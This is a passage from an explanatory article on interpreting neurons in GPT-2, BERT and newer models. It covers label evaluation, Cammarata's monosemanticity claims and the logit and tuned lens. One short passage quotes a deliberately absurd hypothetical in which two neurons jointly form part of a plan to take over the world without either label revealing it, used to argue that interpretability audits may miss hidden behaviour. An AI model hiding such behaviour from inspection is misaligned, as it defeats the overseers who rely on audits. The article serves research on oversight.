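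The researchers then repeated this with more neurons and four collections of text. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of the neurons, showed patterns about as often as neurons did (82%).

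Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, each collection covers only a small part of the language. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's vectors which collection a sentence came from, so the top sentences in different collections came from separate regions of the vector space. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. If one sentence about a song lies far along some direction, other sentences about songs will be nearby, and the top ten will look consistent even if the direction has nothing to do with songs. Third, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

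A few odd sentences also appeared in many lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons. But removing the most unusual 1% or even 10% of the Quora sentences didn't get rid of the illusion.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. About 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections, far more than chance would produce.

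This result doesn't transfer directly to the neurons that OpenAI labelled. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one entry of the vector that BERT uses to represent a whole sentence. Such an entry is more like a single number in GPT-2's residual stream than an MLP neuron, and there is less reason to expect it to mean anything by itself. GPT-2's training text is also more varied than any of their four collections.

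The same problem could still affect MLP neurons to a lesser degree. OpenAI drew both its labelling and its scoring excerpts from GPT-2's training text, so a label that holds only there would still score well. Huang and colleagues tested labels on sentences written by GPT-3.5, which are a different kind of text, so their test is more demanding in this respect. Some of the false positives may have occurred because the neuron activates only in a context that is common on the web but rare in GPT-3.5's sentences.

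### Swapping activations between sentences

A neuron could fire on all country names and nothing else without GPT-2 XL ever using it to answer a question about countries. To test whether the model uses such neurons, Huang and colleagues ran interchange interventions on tasks where the next word depends on the concept in the label. One task uses the template "The capital of … is". To test neurons with labels about locations, for example, they could save the neurons' activations at "Japan" in "The capital of Japan is", then run the model on "The capital of Canada is", replacing the same neurons' activations at "Canada" with the saved ones. The intervention succeeds only if the predicted next word changes from "Ottawa" to "Tokyo".

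For neurons in the second half of the network, the researchers made the replacement at the last token, "is", because the information about the country should have reached that position by then. They filled each template with at least 30 strings, checked that GPT-2 XL answered all of them correctly, and tested 256 random pairs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of pairs on which the intervention succeeded.

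The tasks covered six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, names of people, expressions of time and plural nouns. About 80,000 of OpenAI's labels, or 27%, concern one of these. Each concept had two tasks, because neurons with the same label may have different functions. A neuron in an early layer might detect that a number is present, while one in a later layer might help compare two numbers, but GPT-4 could label both "numerical values".

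The researchers swapped groups of neurons as well as single ones. They ranked the neurons of a layer and replaced the top 1%, 6%, 12%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. In GPT-2 XL, 1% of a layer is 64 neurons. They compared three rankings:

| How the neurons were ranked | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|
| By how well their activations tracked the target strings | By far the largest |
| By the score of a GPT-4 label for the concept | About the same as random, except for numbers |
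| At random | The baseline |

For numbers, the GPT-4 labels did better than random selection but far worse than the ranking by activations. Replacing the whole layer had an effect on every task, most strongly in the first layer, where the 20% of neurons whose activations best tracked the target strings accounted for 80% of the effect. In the middle and later layers, the predictions changed only when the researchers replaced several consecutive layers together.

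Someone who wanted to edit how GPT-2 XL handles locations would therefore do about as well picking neurons at random as searching OpenAI's labels for "locations". But the test used only two tasks per concept, and a neuron could matter in other kinds of sentences. Huang and colleagues point out that each failed task only weakens the case for a label, though a single success would be strong evidence for it.

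### Whether the causal test is fair to single neurons

Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping one neuron changed the prediction in the expected way. They suggest that the important information is spread over many neurons, rather than concluding that single neurons do nothing.

For example, suppose that in their test "Ottawa" has a logit 5 above that of "Tokyo", and 100 neurons carry the information about which country the sentence names. Swapping all 100 would put "Tokyo" 5 ahead. If each neuron contributes equally and the effects add up, swapping one changes the gap by 0.1. "Ottawa" is still 4.9 ahead after one swap and 1 ahead after 40. The accuracy stays at zero until more than half of the neurons are swapped, even though every neuron has an effect. Later parts of the network may also compensate for a change, as *The Hydra Effect* describes for ablated attention heads.

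Whether a test detects a neuron's effect can depend on what the test measures. In GPT-2 Large, copying the activation of Miller and Neo's " an" neuron recovered half of the difference between the logits of " an" and " a". Huang and colleagues counted only changes in the predicted word, so their test could miss an effect of that size.

However, this objection doesn't account for the labels' poor result, because all three rankings selected groups of the same size and the group selected by activations had a large effect. Groups of neurons that matter for these tasks therefore exist, but ranking neurons by GPT-4's labels did not find them.

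Another objection is that the swap tests for something the label doesn't imply. The label "names of countries" implies that the neuron detects whether a country is present, but the capital task tests whether the neuron carries information about which country it is. A perfect detector that fired at exactly 4 on every country would fail, because replacing one 4 with another changes nothing. The experiment could not reveal such a detector because its pairs consisted only of strings that fit the concept.

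This weakens the result as evidence against any particular label. The ranking by activations limits how much this weakens the overall conclusion. That ranking also selected for detectors, since it favoured neurons that were active on strings of the right kind and inactive on other tokens, and those neurons did carry information about the particular string, at least as a group.

OpenAI never offered its labels as claims about output, so they are a poor guide to editing. The output tests that Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran on Llama support the same conclusion.

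### Rebuilding a layer from its labels

OpenAI's ablation score is a different causal test of the same labels. It is measured by running GPT-2 XL with one neuron's real activations replaced by simulated ones. A perfect detector of countries would pass this test if the simulator predicted a 4 on every country. But the test replaces only one neuron while more than 300,000 others run normally, so good scores for individual neurons don't guarantee that the labels would work together.

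The low average simulation score suggests that replacing every neuron in a layer with predictions based on its label would work little better than holding each neuron at its average. Even if every label scored 0.8, the errors from thousands of neurons would enter the residual stream together.

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind on a sparse MLP, whose neurons are inactive most of the time, which usually makes them easier to label. A language model predicted each neuron's activation from its label and the surrounding text, and the researchers substituted these predictions for the real activations in the model under study. This raised the model's loss about as much as replacing the sparse MLP's whole output with zeros. The researchers got similar results with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, and concluded that the labels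 need more detail.

These neurons were not from GPT-2, and the simulator's mistakes also count against the labels. Even so, the experiment shows that labels can each be plausible and still, taken together, fall far short of a working description of a layer.

### Newer tests of the 2023 labels

In early 2023, GPT-4 generated the labels that Huang and colleagues tested, typically from five excerpts per neuron. A stronger explainer would probably make fewer of the mistakes that produce false positives. For example, it might detect that every day of the week in the excerpts comes after "on". It would have more trouble avoiding false negatives, because many involve concepts that probably didn't appear in the five excerpts.

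Later evaluation methods, mainly for sparse autoencoders, have adopted much of Huang and colleagues' approach. *FADE* (2025) gives each label four separate scores, so that a good result on one can't hide a failure on another. The clarity score resembles the test for false positives. A language model writes text that fits the label, and the score is low if this text activates the unit no more than random text does. The faithfulness score is causal. As *Semantic Regexes* describes it, a judge compares the label with what the model writes when the unit is amplified and when it is removed. For a unit in Gemma 2 that affects words about "trouble", *FADE* found that labels based on the tokens the unit promotes scored higher on faithfulness than some labels based on activating text.

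Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either of Huang and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL with labels from a newer explainer. The closest work is *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), a re-analysis of OpenAI's simulation scores. Chen took 400 neurons from OpenAI's release and tested how well one could predict their activations without reading the labels.

OpenAI's files list each neuron's top-activating excerpts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts, and none in the rest, had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations. GPT-4's published simulations, which used the labels, averaged 0.160. For a typical neuron, the label was therefore less useful for prediction than knowing which five excerpts were the top ones. The simulator's prompt contained one excerpt at a time, so this result isn't evidence that GPT-4 exploited the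 order. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, so 0.227 may somewhat overstate how well it predicts.

The re-analysis also separates how well a simulator predicts which excerpts are active from how well it predicts which tokens are active within them. Predicting each excerpt's true average activation, with no information about individual tokens, gave an average correlation of 0.288. Scores above 0.8, like those of the labels that Huang and colleagues tested, would normally require getting the tokens right as well. For labels with low scores, much of the score could come from recognising the general subject of a passage. When Chen gave the same labels to Jev, a newer commercial model, it scored higher than GPT-4, mostly because it was better at telling active excerpts from inactive ones.

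## Whether one neuron has one meaning

Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's best labels for GPT-2 XL covered only half of the strings that activated the neurons they described. GPT-4 may have described the neurons badly, or the neurons may respond to several unrelated things, which no short label could cover. Much of the field accepted the second explanation, and it led many researchers to turn from neurons to sparse autoencoders. Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's labelling project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that explanation in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons in modern models have one main meaning, and that weak tools made neurons look more incoherent than they were.

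### The evidence from 2023

Cammarata writes that OpenAI's project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a count that comes to the same percentage. For 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, GPT-4's label captured more than half of the variance in the activations. That threshold corresponds to a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. 98% of neurons fell below it, even though it is lower than the 0.8 that Bills and colleagues used when they counted over 1,000 well-explained neurons.

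Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small one-layer Anthropic model. A person read text that activated each neuron and scored out of 14 how well a hypothesis explained it. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. The researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this standard very subjective. The latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer scored far higher.

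OpenAI's 1.7% figure depends partly on how well the simulator used each label. In Anthropic's study, people rated neurons without a simulator, so the result is more direct evidence that they couldn't find a single meaning. But those neurons came from one tiny model, and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers in which more specific neurons could form.

### Several labels for one neuron

A neuron that responds to units of measurement and to dates could have two labels. To write them, a program first has to sort the excerpts that activate the neuron into groups, so it needs a measure of how similar two excerpts are.

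*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024), which applies its method to GPT-2 small, takes this measure from the model's own numbers. It multiplies the input of the MLP, entry by entry, by the neuron's input weights:

$$e = w_{\text{in}} \odot \text{LN}(x)$$

The entries of $e$ plus the bias add up to the input to GELU. Suppose a neuron has four input weights, all equal to 1. One excerpt produces the input (4, 4, 0, 0) and another produces (0, 0, 4, 4). Both add up to 8, so the neuron fires equally strongly on both. But the sums come from different entries, so the two vectors $e$ are perpendicular and the excerpts go into different groups.

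Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, use a separate text-embedding model instead. PRISM takes excerpts from the upper end of a neuron's activations, converts them to vectors, clusters the vectors, and has a language model label each cluster. It then measures how similar the labels are. They should be nearly the same for a neuron with one meaning and differ for a polysemantic neuron. The tests include neurons of GPT-2 XL, and Kopf and colleagues report that PRISM's descriptions are more accurate than those from single-label methods.

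NeuronScope uses language-model agents to break the text that activates a neuron into small units of meaning, group these into what the paper calls modes, and revise each mode's label using the neuron's activations as feedback. The resulting labels correlated better with the real activations than labels written in a single pass.

Giving a neuron more labels should bring some improvement, because each extra label is another chance to match a passage. A fair comparison would give the older method the same number of attempts. Multiple labels also make the result harder to use, since five per neuron would give GPT-2 XL about 1.5 million labels.

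Sorting excerpts by subject can also make a neuron with one meaning appear to have several. Huang and colleagues described a neuron that fires on days of the week and on "Google" and "Facebook" when these follow the word "on". A text-embedding model would probably put the days in one cluster and the companies in another. Both clusters' labels would be accurate, but neither would mention the "on" that the excerpts share. Finding several clusters therefore can't establish that a neuron has several meanings, because the method may have missed what the excerpts have in common.

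### A second look at GPT-2 XL

Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL in 2026 and examined 500 randomly chosen neurons. He reckons about 70% of them have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

The newspaper says that he worked alongside modern AI tools. It doesn't say which tools, or whether he or a language model made the final judgement on each neuron. Nor does it give the level of activation above which a passage counted. These details matter more than the size of the sample. For a share of 0.7 among 500 neurons, the standard error is

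$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.02$$

so chance in drawing the sample would move the result by only about four percentage points either way. A different definition of "one main meaning" could move it much further.

Cammarata is more explicit about a separate audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model. The audit counts neuron poles, his term for the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activations. By his estimate, about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related things, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2 to 4%. He notes that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing. He is somewhat against applying the same cutoff to every neuron, because he thinks each neuron's range of activation is informative. This makes the audit hard for anyone else to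 repeat, though it may be sensible for someone studying one neuron closely.

### Why 1.7% and 70% are not the same measurement

In a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, eight or nine should pass OpenAI's 2023 measure, but Cammarata counted about 350. The model's weights haven't changed, so the whole difference comes from the tools and the criterion.

OpenAI's measure is about prediction, and a neuron with a single meaning can easily fail it. Suppose a neuron fires only on units of measurement, on a fraction $p$ of all tokens. When it fires, its activation has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and otherwise it is zero. The simulator knows exactly where the neuron fires but not how strongly, so it predicts the same number each time. The share of variance that it captures is

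$$r^2 = \frac{(1-p)\,m^2}{(1-p)\,m^2 + s^2} \approx \frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

where the approximation holds if the neuron fires rarely. If the strengths follow an exponential distribution, in which weak activations are common and strong ones rare, then $s$ equals $m$ and the share is one half. This label identifies every token on which the neuron fires and makes no false predictions, and it only just reaches the threshold. If the strengths vary any more than that, the neuron counts as uninterpretable.

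A neuron with two meanings can also pass. Suppose it fires at 10 on units of measurement and, equally often, at 5 on the names of fish. A label that mentions only the units, with a perfect simulator, captures about

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 5^2} = 0.8$$

of the variance, although half of the neuron's firings are on fish. So 1.7% was never an estimate of how many GPT-2 XL neurons have one meaning. It is the share for which one particular explainer and simulator, working in early 2023, could predict activations fairly well.

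The 70% figure is about the neurons themselves, as judged by someone looking for a unifying description. A neuron can be in that group even if nobody has written a label that predicts its activations well. For example, Miller and Neo could say clearly what the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes, but not what activates it.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *I Can See Everything*, his review of the essay and the reactions to it. Many readers took from the essay a larger jump, from 1.7% to 90% of language-model neurons being interpretable, and he writes that this did not happen on a like-for-like basis. Measuring how much of the change in GPT-2 XL comes from better explanations would require writing new labels for the 500 neurons and scoring them with OpenAI's original measure.

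### Neurons that branch

Cammarata proposes that a neuron with one origin can look polysemantic because of what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that already detects one thing begins to respond to something close to it, and then to something close to that. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself".

"Diy" connects the letters "iy" to the phrase "do it yourself", since it contains those letters and means the same as the phrase. Someone who saw only that a neuron responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic, because the two have nothing obvious in common.

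Superposition predicts that features can share a neuron without resembling each other, as long as they rarely occur together. If neurons branch instead, each meaning should be close to at least one of the others. Further study of a puzzling neuron could then reveal how its meanings are connected, whereas under superposition there is no such connection to find.

Cammarata's best-known case comes from InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. One of its neurons responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and he had helped present it as an example of a single neuron responding to unrelated concepts. He now says it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires on foxes' faces and pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A neuron for animals' faces should have responded to the dobermann. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black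 Box Assumptions* adds that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Cammarata tested the theory more directly by training versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the smaller networks had coarser neurons. For example, a small network has one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated things together, the smallest networks should instead have had the most arbitrary mixtures. In the improved design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original, which had the same number of parameters and the same training images. He concludes that faults in the original architecture caused much of the difficulty in interpreting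 its neurons.

GPT-2 has no equivalent result yet. It comes in four sizes with the same design, so one could check whether a concept that has one neuron in GPT-2 small has several narrower ones in GPT-2 XL. It is harder to establish whether GPT-2's own neurons branched during training, because OpenAI never released the training snapshots. The replicas that Gurnee and colleagues studied could show only whether neurons in models of the same design tend to branch.

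Cammarata also found chains in language models where the form of the text hid the connection. Mowshowitz quotes his account of a neuron in a large model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". An explainer that didn't decode or translate the excerpts would report three unrelated meanings.

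### How far down the activations to look

Nearly every account of a neuron's meaning becomes less tidy as one includes weaker activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weak activations bring in voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Here are some invented counts for a neuron of that sort:

| Activations included | Number of tokens | About the Titanic | Share |
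|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% of the maximum | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Above 40% of the maximum | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Above 10% of the maximum | 1,000 | 410 | 41% |

A researcher who requires four-fifths of the activity to concern one subject would conclude that this neuron has one meaning at either of the higher cutoffs, but not at the lowest. Cammarata thinks weak activations mostly add related things, which a broader description, such as ships of the steam age, would still cover. He also says that some apparently unrelated activity on the Titanic neuron comes just before the word "boat", which his tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

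Weak activations can safely be ignored only if the model makes little use of them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured this use in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The model is a mixture-of-experts, so each token passes through only some of the groups of neurons in a layer. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those groups on every run, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

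A 2.9% increase is small for such a drastic change, but the weak activations clearly do something. If the loss started at 2.0, it would rise to 2.058, and the probability the model gives to the correct next token would fall by about 6% on a typical token. An average over ordinary text could also hide a larger effect on some rare kind of text.

GPT-2 might give a different result. Gurnee and colleagues found that, apart from the universal neurons, most neurons in their replicas had inputs to GELU that roughly followed a bell curve. Such a neuron has no clear gap between firing and not firing, so a description of its strongest activations may leave out more of what it does. The removal experiment would also need care on GPT-2, because most of the model's neuron activations lie between −0.17 and 0, and setting thousands of slightly negative numbers to zero at once would push the residual stream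 in a constant direction. Replacing each activation with its average would avoid that.

### Why newer models are only partly comparable

The neurons in Qwen and Llama have a different design from those in GPT-2. Where a GPT-2 neuron has one input vector, a neuron in a gated MLP has two, and its activation is a product:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth function, much like GELU, that lets positive gate values through and reduces negative ones to near zero. The second factor can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly positive or negative. When it is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream.

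This is why Cammarata's Qwen audit counts poles. If a neuron responds to one subject with positive activations and to an unrelated subject with negative ones, the audit records two poles with one meaning each, rather than one neuron with two meanings. A GPT-2 neuron effectively has only a positive pole, because its activation never falls below about −0.17. The 90% for Qwen3-32B and the 70% for GPT-2 XL therefore count different things, as well as coming from different models.

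Gated neurons and GPT-2's ungated neurons both add a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's activation. Arguments about what that vector can mean should therefore apply to GPT-2 too, but percentages measured in gated models may not hold for it.

Model size may matter too. Cammarata expects larger models to be easier to understand because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise, but Bills and colleagues had found that their scores fell steeply as models grew. Both could be right if narrower neurons are also harder for a 2023 explainer to describe from five excerpts. Cammarata's reasoning would suggest that GPT-2 small has broader neurons than GPT-2 XL.

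### Tests in gated models

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's meaning by its role in the network. For each neuron, they trace which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output. They group the neuron's activations by these connections and call each group a mode. Two passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. They report that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode with a far larger causal effect than the rest. But a neuron that responds to Colorado also has a rare "Tornado" mode, and they say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

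They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a judge model used a description to distinguish random text from passages on which the neuron fired, with 95% accuracy. Like other detection tests, this one is poor at catching descriptions that are too broad.

Their stricter simulation test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted token by token from the description, much as OpenAI's ablation score does. This recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron, so the share of the total damage is lower. If 80% of the damage were recoverable, for example, the descriptions would have recovered about 58% of the total. This is still much better than OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL would suggest, since predictions from those labels captured only a few per cent of the variance on average.

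A language model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions must therefore have captured something about what activates the neurons most strongly, but the result doesn't rule out other text activating them too.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a question about a password-cracking tool and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the token "John", because the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. The neuron therefore has the same effect on the output in both questions, although it looks polysemantic from its inputs. Transluce's automatic label for the neuron, which was based on when it activates,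 doesn't mention the name.

A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This seems to conflict with the work of Avrahamy and colleagues, who split the output vectors of single Llama neurons into several lists of tokens. The results are compatible if one neuron's lists are usually related, or if only one of them matters in a given context.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. That would fit the failure of single-neuron swaps in GPT-2 XL, because a fact can depend on many neurons that each have a readable meaning but are not decisive individually.

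In their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by reading what activates them and what they contribute, with no further training. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods. A neuron with several meanings could still be useful in this way if its other meanings seldom came up in the test.

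Researchers also abandoned neurons because they believed that any one computation would involve too many of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with the latents of sparse autoencoders as units for tracing circuits, the sets of parts that together produce a particular behaviour. They used gradients to estimate each unit's effect on the output and found that circuits can be built from as few neurons as latents. On a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama, around a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

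Circuits made of neurons were not much larger than circuits made of latents. They should have been if Llama spread every concept thinly over many neurons, so this is evidence against that view. It is weaker evidence on whether each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron that helps with verb agreement could do an unrelated job in a different task.

### Is the definition too loose?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata's essay defines single-meaning neurons too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

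The link between "Iy" and "do it yourself" is convincing, but a determined reader could connect most pairs of concepts with enough intermediate steps. Elaborate descriptions increase the risk of a spurious link. One neuron in the essay supposedly responds to the feeling of being proved right when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. That description may be correct, but it is so specific that it needs a test on new text, including stories about bargains that lack the feeling.

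How much a loose criterion would inflate the result for GPT-2 XL depends on how often the judge finds a unifying meaning where there is none. Let $f$ be the rate at which this happens for truly arbitrary mixtures, and $t$ the true share of neurons with one main meaning. If the judge never misses a real one, then

$$0.70 = t + f\,(1 - t), \qquad t = \frac{0.70 - f}{1 - f}$$

If $f$ were 0.2, the true share would be about 63%, and if it were 0.4, the share would be 50%. One could measure $f$ by shuffling together excerpts from two randomly chosen neurons and asking the judge for a single meaning. Hindustan Times mentions no such control for the GPT-2 sample. A control would be useful because, in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, people found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline in their work on Qwen.

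Cammarata replies that the exact percentage isn't very important. He included one because early reviewers felt lost without it, and he regards it as a rough indication of a network's state. He thinks the important question is why several things share a neuron. If they share it because the network treats them as similar, he thinks a neuron with two or three meanings should be described as one neuron with grouped meanings. This only partly answers the charge of looseness. Grouped meanings may satisfy someone who wants to know why a network learned a neuron, but someone who plans to delete the neuron still has to consider the side effects for each meaning separately.

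### No guarantee of a complete description

Nanda's other objection, as reported by Hindustan Times, is that one may understand some of what a neuron does without ever being sure of having the whole picture. This would remain a problem even if the true share were well above 70%. In the newspaper's deliberately absurd example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Neither neuron's label would mention the plan, even if both labels were correct.

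Weak activations make this worse, because a description of a neuron's main meaning leaves out whatever the neuron does at lower levels. A dangerous behaviour might be rare enough to have almost no effect on the average loss. Tigges and colleagues' experiment, which removed 92.2% of the activations, therefore supports ignoring those activations when explaining ordinary behaviour, but gives much less assurance about unusual behaviour.

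Cammarata's answer, quoted by Mowshowitz, is that interpretability is like a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where every solved part restricts what the others can be. A wrong or incomplete description of one neuron should then conflict with what researchers know about the neurons that feed into it or read from it. On this view, it may be easier to understand a whole network than to search it for one worrying behaviour. The strongest version of the view is that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, which Cammarata calls highly speculative. Mowshowitz considers the work an important advance, but doesn't think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved.

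GPT-2 would be a reasonable model for testing the jigsaw argument, since GPT-2 small has only 36,864 neurons and researchers already understand some of its circuits. So far the only published evidence for GPT-2 is the figure of about 70% from Cammarata, who has a stake in the answer. Goodfire's business is interpretability, and IBTimes UK reports that the company was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026. Cammarata also co-wrote the companion paper with four others. By its own description, the essay is informal and a working hypothesis, and Head Topics quotes academics who point out that its findings had not been peer reviewed. Shone and Dunlap's posts and the circuit experiments of Arora and colleagues come from outside Goodfire and support the same conclusion, but their results are for gated models.

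## Reading the residual stream as next-token predictions

A neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream whenever it fires, so a researcher can study that vector on its own. The stream is harder to describe because it combines the outputs of many components. Halfway through GPT-2 XL, the vector at one position is the sum of contributions from about 150,000 neurons and 600 attention heads. One way to interpret this vector is to see which token GPT-2 would predict if it stopped at that point.

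### The logit lens

The logit lens applies GPT-2's last two steps, the final layer normalisation and the unembedding, to the vector from an earlier layer. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, the readout is

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{LN}_{\text{final}}(x^{\ell})\big)$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) credits the method to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who introduced it in 2020. The method needs no training and uses the same projection that researchers apply to a single neuron's output vector. Because every layer only adds to the stream, the readout is what GPT-2 would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

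Take the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3, which contains the words "we train GPT-3, an autoregressive language model with 175 billion parameters". Here are the lens's top tokens for GPT-2 XL at two points in that sentence:

| Text so far ends in | Top token at an intermediate layer | Top token at the end | Token in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an aut" | "oreceptor" | "oregressive" | "oregressive" |
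| "model with 175" | "million" | "," | "billion" |

In the first row, an intermediate layer predicts a biology word that begins with "aut", and later layers replace it with the right word. In the second row, the intermediate guess is sensible but the final one is wrong. After "an", the early guesses include "enormous" and "massive", which fit both the grammar and the subject. Usually, the first few layers give odd tokens, the next give words of roughly the right kind, and the guesses then improve. By the middle layers, GPT-2's final choice is often already near the top of the list.

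Some predictions appear much later. For example, a text explains that "plasma" can mean a state of matter, and its next sentence breaks off at "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word becomes the top prediction only in the last few layers. Until then, the lens shows no sign that GPT-2 will copy the earlier word.

Before the first layer, the lens more or less returns the current input token, because GPT-2's unembedding matrix is the transpose of its embedding matrix. After one layer, that token usually ranks far down the list of predictions, and the readout is already closer to the final prediction than to the input.

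### Where the logit lens fails

GPT-2's design doesn't guarantee that the unembedding will produce meaningful predictions from a middle layer. A network could store the same information in different directions after each layer and still make the same predictions. But each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing its contents, so directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Belrose and colleagues also found that removing any one layer of Pythia 6.9B, apart from the first, hardly affected its predictions, which suggests that neighbouring layers use similar representations.

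Belrose and colleagues compared how the entries of the residual stream vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B. The patterns became less similar as the layers got further apart, and often changed sharply just before the output. A few entries also vary far more than the rest, and these are unevenly distributed across layers. The unembedding is fitted to the last layer's format, so it may decode vectors from earlier layers incorrectly. This would explain why GPT-2's early readouts include irrelevant words like "Garland".

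The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. On EleutherAI's GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

Even a plausible readout can be biased. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large body of text, once for the lens ($\bar q_\ell$) and once for the model's real output ($\bar p$), and computed the divergence

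$$D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q_\ell)$$

For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Four bits means the lens's average probabilities for the tokens the model predicts are too low by a factor of about 16. The final predictions of the 160-million and 12-billion-parameter versions of Pythia differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

One cause is that the lens replaces the later layers' output with zero, although their average contribution isn't zero. Suppose the layers after the sixth raise the logit of " the" by 4 on every text. The readout at layer 6 will then understate the odds of " the" by a factor of about 55. Someone comparing readouts across layers would see those odds rise in the later layers and might attribute the rise to something in this particular text.

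The lens also leaves out information that isn't about the next token. In "The capital of France is", the vector at "France" is used to predict "is", but it also carries information about France for attention heads at later positions to read. That information may not align with any token's row of the unembedding. Entropy neurons are an extreme case, since they write almost entirely into directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero.

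### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for the average contribution and the changing format by training a small translator for each layer. It multiplies the vector by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a constant vector $b_\ell$ before applying the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x^{\ell}) = W_U\, \text{LN}_{\text{final}}\big(A_\ell\, x^{\ell} + b_\ell\big)$$

The constant can stand in for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix can convert the layer's directions into those of the final layer. Training changes only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, and minimises the average divergence between the model's own final prediction $p$ and the lens's prediction:

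$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, \text{softmax}(\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x^{\ell}))\big)\Big]$$

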